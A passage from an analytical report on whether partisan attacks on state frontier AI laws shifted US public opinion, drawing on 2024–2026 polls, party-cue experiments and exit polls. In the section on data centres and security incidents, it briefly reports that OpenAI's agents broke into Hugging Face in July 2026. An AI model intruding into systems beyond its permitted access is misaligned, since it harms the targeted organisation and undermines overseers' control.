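OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law suggests that by May at least two leading developers could tolerate state frontier rules. Their support is not evidence of what Google, Meta or the investors thought, and OpenAI may have been more willing to accept a third similar law than the first.

Republican officials who agreed with a Republican president may also have sincerely believed in a single national standard, which is hard to distinguish from deference. Utah's example helps partly to separate the two motives. Republican leaders in the Utah House defended the states' right to regulate AI in 2025, then let Fiefia's bill die in 2026 after the White House objected. They could have believed in that right and still disliked this bill, but pressure from Washington explains the timing better than a long-held belief in a national standard would.

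The political climate has changed for Fiefia's new bill. Since February, Trump has signed a safety accord with the largest AI companies, and Cox has asked for safety reports on advanced models. If the White House stays out of the 2027 session and Utah's House still shelves the bill, deference to the White House will look like a weaker explanation for what happened in 2026.

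## Opinion surveys and experiments on party cues

A Republican legislator could drop a frontier AI bill because the White House asked, but voters were under no such pressure. If the attacks of 2025 had made catastrophic-risk law partisan, support for it should have fallen more among Republican voters than among Democratic voters. In 2026 the two groups disagreed about whether the government was regulating AI enough, but their views on safety tests and loss of control were much closer. There is little sign that the attacks caused the disagreement.

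### Where the parties stood in 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found one of the widest partisan gaps. Asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it was not.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, offered more choices. It asked 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80% chose "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats chose "too much". Most of the gap in "too little" answers came from people who chose "about the right amount", who made up 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats.

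In 2026, many respondents took "the government" to mean Trump's administration. A Republican who approves of Trump may say he is handling AI well without objecting to stricter rules, so both questions partly measure opinions of him.

Questions about safety itself produced smaller partisan gaps. In a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so some may have been thinking of data security rather than AI safety. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a Fox News poll of 15–18 May 2026, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, in which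 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked questions closer to the content of the frontier laws. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72% of each party backed mandatory safety tests before release, and that 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats wanted Congress to address loss of control. The parties were further apart on a "formal review process" for models before wide release. According to the Miami Herald, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported one in the institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June.

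In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute wants the policies it asked about, and its choice of questions may have raised support for them. This question left out voluntary reviews, which Trump had asked companies to accept eight days before the poll began. But favorable wording should raise support in both parties, so it doesn't obviously explain why Republicans and Democrats gave such similar answers. Sacks compared AI to climate change that same month, but Republican voters evidently didn't regard loss of control as a Democratic cause when pollsters described it without naming a party.

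### Whether Republican views changed after June 2025

These figures show only where voters stood in 2026. In the longest series that began before the attacks, respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In a survey of 5,023 adults on 9–15 June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Two years earlier, the figures were 59% and 46%.

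Republicans were therefore growing less worried before most of the attacks on state laws, so any further drop in concern in 2026 might only have continued that trend.

Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question with the same wording on 22–28 June 2026, and 52% of the 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited (margin of error 1.8 points). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the result down by age but not by party. But the total had risen two points in a year, so concern could have fallen sharply among Republicans only if it had risen about as sharply among everyone else.

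The total was also 52% in 2023. About half the country had been uneasy about AI for three years when Sacks blamed the election season for a panic about it. This only partly answers him, because he was speaking in September about fears of catastrophe, and the survey question was about daily life.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* has results by party from before and after the attacks. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table gives the share who had "not too much" or none. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

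| | 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 points |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 points |
| Republicans minus Democrats | +16 points | −13 points | −29 points |

Republicans were 16 points more sceptical than Democrats in 2024 but 13 points less sceptical by February 2026. Democrats accounted for more than two-thirds of this 29-point swing.

Sampling error can't explain a swing that large. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. If about 2,300 of them belonged to each party, and the earlier survey was similar in size, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be roughly 5 points.

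The swing is still poor evidence that the attacks worked, because the question measures confidence in the government rather than support for regulation. A Democrat may want strict rules but doubt that Trump would write them, and a Republican may have gained confidence because Trump replaced Joe Biden, who was president in 2024.

The timing also suggests that the change of president was the main cause. On 24–30 March 2025, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans said they had little or no trust. The wording differs from the confidence question, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Democrats were already the more sceptical party by 18 points, two months after Trump took office and well before Cruz called California's bill "left-wing".

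Republicans also became more confident in the companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the Axios Harris poll, where 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Trump's enthusiasm for the industry is itself a party cue, and it could make Republicans less eager for safety rules even if they had heard nothing about California or doomers.

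The evidence on support for regulation points slightly the other way. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April 2025 that 69% of adults were dissatisfied with the government's efforts, and the March 2026 edition found 74%. A campaign that turned many people against regulation would normally have lowered that figure, though a rise among Democrats and independents could hide a fall among Republicans.

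The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its question twice in 2026. Between the February–March survey and the June–July one, the share saying "too little" rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats, so the gap narrowed from 24 points to 22. With about 500 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error on that two-point change is about 10 points if the surveys are treated as separate samples. The true margin is somewhat smaller because the centre mostly interviewed the same people twice. Both surveys came after the attacks of 2025, so they can't show an immediate effect, but they give some reason to doubt that Republicans were still moving away from regulation in 2026.

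Combining different pollsters' figures to fill the missing years would be a mistake. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found 88% of Democrats wanting more from the government, while an Annenberg survey that ended the same month found 77%. Quinnipiac offered two answers and Annenberg three. Comparing Quinnipiac's March figure with Annenberg's summer one would suggest an eight-point fall among Democrats, but Annenberg's own surveys show a small rise.

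### Data centres, jobs and the July hack

Other events were also changing people's minds about AI at the time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that, in about four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Republican opinion on an AI issue could evidently move quickly in a direction the White House didn't want.

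Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists the complaints behind this as electricity rates, water use and doubts about job creation. These complaints crossed party lines and had little to do with catastrophe. Candidates and outside groups amplified them, and had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning data centres, according to an NPR estimate in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). People were also more worried about work. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

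A Republican angry about his electricity bill may tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI more, but have no opinion about biological weapons. Such answers could hide a real effect of the attacks. If Sacks's messages had lowered Republican support for AI rules by five points while anger about data centres raised it by ten, surveys would show a five-point rise.

AI security incidents could have had a similar effect, but most of the survey results by party predate the biggest one. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The surveys also predate Trump calling the alarm a "hoax" in September and then signing the safety accord. Republican voters' views could have shifted in either direction after that.

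### Polls on the moratorium and preemption

Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*, published while Cruz was trying to save the moratorium clause, says polling showed that a ban on state regulation was "massively unpopular" with both parties' voters. This is weak evidence of how Republicans felt, because Public Citizen is a consumer group that was lobbying against the clause and its statement includes no figures.

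Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues are academic pollsters at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with less of a stake in the result. Their *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported agreement between the parties on regulating AI and contrasted it with the moratorium. But we can't tell from a person's support for AI regulation which level of government they want to do it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government. In each party, 15% chose state governments, and 37% of Republicans weren't sure or didn't answer.

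Few Republicans wanted states in charge, so senators who defended states' rights may not have been following their voters. But Republicans were no more opposed to state control than Democrats were. If they had accepted that state AI law was a blue-state project, one would expect them to be more opposed. The survey question is also limited, because a person can want the federal government to take the lead and still want California to keep its law, which is roughly what floor preemption would allow.

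A Fox News poll published a week after Trump's order against state AI laws found that about 80% of voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, but that voters were divided over who should regulate it (Balara, 2025).

When so many people are unsure, respondents can take their opinion from a question's wording. Asking whether Congress should replace a "patchwork" of 50 state laws gives them the main argument for preemption and none against it. Asking whether Congress should stop states from protecting children does the reverse. Naming Trump or California also lets respondents who know nothing about the policy answer by party. A Republican who says yes to "Do you support President Trump's plan for a single national AI standard?" may only be expressing support for Trump.

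Comparing separate polls can't establish the size of these effects, because the polls also differ in date, sample and much else. A pollster would have to test the different wordings on randomly chosen halves of the same sample.

### How experiments isolate a party cue

Researchers also measure party cues by randomly varying the wording in this way. They describe a policy to everyone in the same terms, then tell some people, chosen at random, that a party or leader supports or opposes it. Random selection should make the two groups otherwise alike, so any difference in their answers, beyond sampling error, is the effect of the cue. Data centres and election advertising can't distort the comparison, since they affect both groups equally.

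Trump was unusual in having taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), an experiment run soon after his first inauguration. They asked respondents about ten policies, including the minimum wage. They told some that Trump supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and told a comparison group nothing about him. All the statements reflected things he had said.

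Republicans who heard that Trump took a liberal position gave more liberal answers, and those who heard that he took a conservative one gave more conservative answers, which suggests that they weren't judging policies by content alone. The people most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, self-described conservatives, and those who knew little about politics.

The same could happen with AI safety, where many people have no settled view. But an experiment ensures that everyone in the group gets the message, whereas in real politics people may never hear it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that a message changes people's opinions only if they receive it, and that people who follow politics closely receive far more messages. So the voters who would be easiest to sway on SB 53 may also be the least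 likely to have heard Sacks attack it. In the summer of 2026, only 36% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI of any kind. Presumably far fewer had heard about a California disclosure law.

An argument can also persuade people without a party cue. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a survey released that August in which respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic AI proposals in the survey, which Congress was then considering. To change that, Sacks's structural complaint would have had to be more persuasive than the innovation argument, or to reach voters with a party label attached.

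Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg did not test the blue-state, doomer or Anthropic messages in the surveys described here. An experiment to test them could start by plainly describing SB 53 as a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Researchers would then randomly assign people to one of five groups.

| Group | What people read after the description |
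|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing more |
| Blue state | Democrats in California passed this law, and Trump's advisers oppose it |
| Doomer | Trump's advisers say that people with exaggerated fears of AI are behind such laws |
| Anthropic | Trump's advisers say that Anthropic wants such laws in order to hurt its rivals |
| Argument only | Some people say that separate state rules are costly for start-ups |

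The last group is included because Sacks's attacks mixed party signals with ordinary arguments about cost. If Republicans turned against the law as much after reading about start-ups as after reading about California's Democrats, the party label would add little.

Researchers would need to report each party's answers separately. Suppose the blue-state message cut Republican support from 60% to 52% and raised Democratic support from 80% to 84%. The gap between the parties would widen by 12 points, but only eight of those would come from Republicans. The experiment should also ask about a law the critics have not attacked, such as protections for children using chatbots, to check whether the message reduced support for AI rules in general.

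An experiment would need about 1,500 Republicans in each of five groups, or 7,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in support from 60%. Detecting a ten-point drop would take about 400 per group. A typical national poll includes only a few hundred Republicans, so a small study that found no effect would be weak evidence that there is none.

Interviewing people again some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted. Researchers could also add a group who read that Trump had signed a safety accord with the AI companies, to test whether his signature could restore Republican support.

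### The November exit polls

More than half of voters said in the NBC exit poll on 3 November 2026 that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a nearly identical result but describes it as being about AI data centres. The networks may well have used the same question, since NBC ran its poll with other news organisations.

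If the question was about data centres, we can learn very little from the answers about catastrophic risk. Even if it covered both subjects, a voter worried about water and a voter worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer. The result also doesn't show how important AI was to voters compared with other issues. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian newspaper's account of the NBC results, lists the six options voters had when asked to name the country's most important issue, and AI wasn't one of them. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%.

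The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported plans to question more than 75,000 people at polling places, by phone and online. A sample that large makes sampling error small, but a question about data centres doesn't measure views on safety plans or incident reports.

The exit polls are more useful for judging whether Republican voters follow their leaders on AI. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, even though Trump wanted the industry to build quickly, and that these opponents still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Among all voters who opposed local data centres, most backed Democrats. Republicans could evidently disagree with the administration about one part of AI policy without changing their vote. However, they can see a data centre in their area, and it may raise their electricity bills, while they have no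 comparable experience to help them check what Sacks told them about SB 53.
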